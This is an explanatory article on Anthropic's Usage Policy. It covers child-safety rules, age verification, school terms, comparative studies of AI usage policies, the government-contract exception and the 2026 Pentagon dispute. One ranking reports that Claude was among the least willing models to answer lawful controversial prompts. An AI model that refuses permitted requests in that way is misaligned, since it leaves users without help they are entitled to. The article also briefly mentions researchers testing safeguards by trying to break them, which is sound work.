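The standard "Do Not Compromise Children's Safety" instead protects children from exploitation and abuse by anyone who uses Claude, including adults on services restricted to adults. Among other things, it prohibits child sexual abuse material, grooming, and content that impersonates a minor to groom a child.

The 2026 policy defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of local law, and states that the ban on sexualizing minors includes fiction and roleplay. The 2024 text prohibited using Claude to "facilitate or depict" any form of child abuse, but the current clause covers only facilitating it. A survivor's memoir could have violated the old rule, while the new one leaves room for a non-sexual account of abuse.

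According to the guidance for developers, every company that builds on the API, whatever its size, is responsible for suitable safeguards against child exploitation. Its users might upload abuse images or use Claude's answers to groom a child. The guidance suggests tools such as hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, but does not require any particular tool. It also notes the legal duty of US platforms to report apparent abuse material they know of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic also reports such material to the center.

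### Age checks and schools

Anthropic has begun to enforce its age limit with data from app stores. Some U.S. states now require the stores to verify users' ages and share the result with developers. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, the Claude app uses this information to block people under 18, and the company is introducing the check state by state. CyberInsider reported that, under a policy change due in July 2026, Anthropic may also ask some users to prove their age or identity. Depending on the method, it may collect identity documents, photographs or facial geometry. Anthropic did not specify what would trigger a check.

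Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* cover teachers and schools but do not give pupils access, and a school may make the services available only to its own employees. Teachers and schools must also follow the Usage Policy. Teachers may enter pupils' data if the school has the legal authority to share it, and Anthropic may not train its models on what they submit. A school that wants pupils to talk to Claude directly would presumably need a product from another company, which would have to follow the guidelines for minors.

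## How did the press, developers, researchers and governments respond?

Reporters in May 2024 wrote mainly about the new rules for minors. Researchers were more interested in how AI companies write and enforce such policies. The longest dispute was about governments, because Anthropic had reserved the right to relax its rules for them.

### Press and developers

TechCrunch's May 10 report focused on access for minors. Website Planet led with the same subject, then gave only a sentence or two each to the restructuring, the election rules, the high-risk uses and the limits on biometric data.

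Its list of safeguards for minors omitted the one duty that the policy itself spells out, telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. A developer could meet that duty without naming Claude or Anthropic. The policy came closer to requiring a name for high-risk uses, where a business had to disclose that it was "using our services" to inform its decisions.

Developers left little public record of their views on the restructured rules. They may have approved, not noticed, or complained to Anthropic in private. In June, forum users commented more on the exceptions for governments, which some saw as a compromise to win large customers. The clearest evidence that the policy hindered users came in 2025, when Anthropic reported that some had objected to the ban on political content, but did not say how many.

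The new policy reached customers through their contracts, but these don't show how customers felt about it. The reseller Carahsoft publishes Anthropic's terms for U.S. government buyers. Buyers must follow the Usage Policy, which the terms also identify by its former name, and answer reasonable requests for information, including about how they use the service.

### How Anthropic's rules compared with others

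*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, by Kevin Klyman of Stanford and Harvard, compares the policies of 30 developers. Klyman listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one policy prohibited, then recorded which policies contained each prohibition, counting only those with wording nearly identical to the list's.

Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 prohibitions, more than any other. Cohere and OpenAI had 46 each, and the average for developers that do not release their models for download was 20. The study came out after the Usage Policy took effect, but its table of policies dates from April 18, 2024, so the 69 prohibitions are those of the AUP, before Anthropic added more in June.

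A count like this is a rough measure of strictness. A policy that gives ten examples of fraud scores higher than one that bans all fraud in a single sentence, and all 30 policies had a general ban on illegal content. The comparison is more useful for particular subjects:

- Nine developers restricted political content, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Meta did not.
- Five restricted legal and financial advice, and Anthropic was one of them.
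- Four explicitly banned content promoting eating disorders. Anthropic was not among them in April, but its June policy added disordered eating to the rule on self-harm.

Klyman also calculated how often each pair of policies agreed on whether to prohibit something. Anthropic's policy agreed with those of six other developers on Amazon's cloud platform, including Amazon itself, in fewer than 60% of categories. To enforce every developer's policy, a cloud company would have to apply several quite different sets of rules at once, and Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies did so.

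### Enforcement and its costs

The study's main criticism was that developers write the rules alone and disclose little about how they apply them. Of 14 developers that had submitted transparency reports to an earlier project, ten gave some general details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason. Klyman argued that without such information, outsiders cannot tell whether a policy limits dangerous uses or mainly serves as public relations.

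Anthropic later answered part of this criticism with figures on its election work, but they covered only one subject in one year. It decided to lift the ban on political persuasion after users objected, which shows that users could have some influence even though they had no formal part in writing the rules.

Strict enforcement also has drawbacks. Developers usually have to monitor conversations to find violations, which creates a privacy risk if they protect the data badly. Anthropic and several other developers banned drug-related content, which can hinder charities that try to make drug use less dangerous.

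Safety researchers face a similar problem, because they test a model's safeguards by trying to break them. Klyman cites earlier work that found no comprehensive exemption for researchers at any of seven major developers, and an open letter on the subject with more than 350 signatures. Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited deliberately bypassing the safeguards to get harmful outputs "without an authorized use-case approved by Anthropic". Researchers could get permission, but they had to ask the company whose product they wanted to test.

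### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and Anthropic's score fell by five points. The researchers rewrote the indicators between the two years, which may explain part of these declines. They also had to collect Anthropic's information themselves because the company did not submit a report.

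Some of the new indicators bear directly on the Usage Policy. They cover how and how often a company enforces its policy, and its five largest government contracts. But the total score depends mostly on other things, such as training data and computing power, so it is weak evidence about the policy.

A ranking by The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, used companies' terms and policies collected in May and June 2025, when Anthropic's June 2024 rules still applied. The researchers also gave each of eight models 64 prompts on lawful but controversial topics. The total score combined these results with scores for areas such as openness, training and user support.

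| Model | Terms and policies (out of 16) | Answers to prompts (out of 16) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11 | 16.0 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 4 | 12.8 | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 7 | 11.7 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 4 | 14.6 | 58.4% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 3 | 15.2 | 57.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 4 | 15.2 | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 3 | 12.8 | 31.5% |
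| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 2 | 8.5 | 21.9% |

Anthropic ranked second for its written rules, but Claude ranked second to last for its willingness to answer. A company can therefore have a permissive policy and a cautious model, or the reverse. The score for written rules does not measure Anthropic's ban on campaigning, because the researchers concentrated on hate speech and disinformation. They found that most companies' rules on both subjects were vague.

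Every model except DeepSeek's wrote abstract arguments more readily than social media posts. Caution about posts that people might publish is a more likely common cause than policy bans such as Anthropic's ban on advocacy, which applies to Claude. Google's and Meta's models showed the same pattern, and Klyman had found no ban on political content in those companies' policies in 2024.

The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, also tested models' answers in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It found that widely used models from five companies, including Anthropic, were significantly less likely to criticize regimes that restrict free expression. Anthropic's usage rules don't easily explain this, since the company had dropped its general ban on political advocacy the year before.

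### The clause for government customers

The introduction to the 2024 policy says Anthropic may adapt the restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers" to fit the customer's public mission and legal authorities. Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The Acceptable Use Policy had no such clause.

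Anthropic described its first use of this power in a post about making Claude available to governments. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had gone on sale in Amazon's cloud marketplace for the U.S. intelligence community. Anthropic had also written exceptions into its contracts to let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them.

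Suppose an agency wants Claude to trace the movements and messages of a suspected trafficking ring abroad. The ordinary policy prohibits tracking people without their consent, whatever the agency's legal powers. A contract with the exception could allow it. The agency still could not use Claude to write propaganda discrediting the ring's political allies or to break into the ring's computers, because Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations. It also kept its bans on censorship and on the design or use of weapons.

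The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. A model at a higher level would not have qualified automatically.

It isn't certain which June version first contained the clause, but June 6 is the better-supported date because it appears on Anthropic's archived page containing the clause. Anthropic also issued a version on June 26, and Best of AI's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*, an entry on a site that collects AI news, gives the same date for the announcement. Anthropic may have added the clause on June 26 and archived the amended text under the earlier date. Anthropic's support article on the 2024 changes does not mention government exceptions, which fits the later date but is weak evidence because the article is only a short summary.

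### Universal rules with private exceptions

According to ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out*, the clause makes the Universal Usage Standards "not truly universal". A government may be able to use Claude in ways that would get a private user banned, and Anthropic alone decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

The text supports this criticism. The clause does not exclude any prohibition from negotiation, and it does not require Anthropic to publish the contracts or disclose how many exist. The June announcement named one permitted purpose and several bans that remained, but it was not part of the policy. Anthropic also presented the intelligence exceptions as an example of how it was adapting its agreements, which left unclear whether it had made others.

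Compliance is also hard to check. Government buyers must answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, but an agency that uses Claude on classified systems may be unable to share much. Anthropic promised to evaluate its government partnerships and their effects regularly, but did not promise to publish the results.

The case for some exceptions is still strong. Anthropic reasoned that governments have needs, missions and legal authorities that other customers lack. A ban on tracking people without their consent stops stalkers, but it would also stop an agency from tracing a trafficker, even under a court order. Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism by listing the rules it had relaxed, without naming the agencies or their operations.

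Anthropic expanded this business over the following year. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that it offered Claude to U.S. intelligence and defense agencies through government contractors, around the time that Meta opened its models to national security work. *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence use* covers the launch of Claude Gov, a service for these agencies, about eleven months after the June 2024 announcement.

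### Police work and domestic surveillance

In September 2025, U.S. officials complained about Anthropic's limits on law enforcement uses. According to Gizmodo, agencies were using Claude for national security work, including cybersecurity, but the policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance. The policy also had fewer exceptions than competitors' policies.

Gizmodo's comparison with OpenAI shows that the disagreement was about whether monitoring should require authorization or consent. OpenAI restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow any monitoring that is legal. Anthropic's 2024 rule depended on the consent of the person being tracked. Police with a valid warrant would have the authorization that OpenAI's wording seems to require, but they would rarely have the suspect's consent.

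Officials could reasonably object that legislatures and courts already decide when the police may watch someone. Klyman had raised a related concern in 2024, noting that the public had not democratically chosen technology companies to decide which uses of AI are acceptable. But legislators wrote many surveillance laws before software could read millions of messages cheaply, so a use may be legal only because nobody had considered it. Anthropic's restriction also applied only to its own product, so the police could still investigate by other means.

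### The conflict with the Pentagon

The dispute grew much more serious in early 2026, when months of negotiations between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, ended in an impasse over the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. In a February 27 statement, Anthropic (2026) said it supported all lawful national security uses except those two.

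Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on X that day that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. It kept the exceptions partly because it doubted the reliability of current AI models.

If the exceptions had never affected a mission, little would have changed in practice whether the department accepted them or Anthropic dropped them. The two sides were mainly arguing over who would decide on future uses.

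President Trump also announced a ban on the federal government's use of Claude. *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* recounts that he first demanded that agencies stop immediately, then gave them six months to phase it out. Planning for air strikes on Iran the next day relied on Claude for intelligence assessments and identifying targets.

In its June 2024 announcement, Anthropic allowed one kind of intelligence work and kept all other restrictions, including the ban on the use of weapons. By February 2026, it was willing to support every lawful national security use except two. Outsiders could see little of this change in the published policy, because the government clause allowed Anthropic to make it through contracts.

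The current Usage Policy keeps that clause word for word, but the public rules around it have become more explicit. Anthropic now prohibits developing or operating software for weapons functions, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". A defense agency that wanted to use Claude for any of these would need a contract that permits it.
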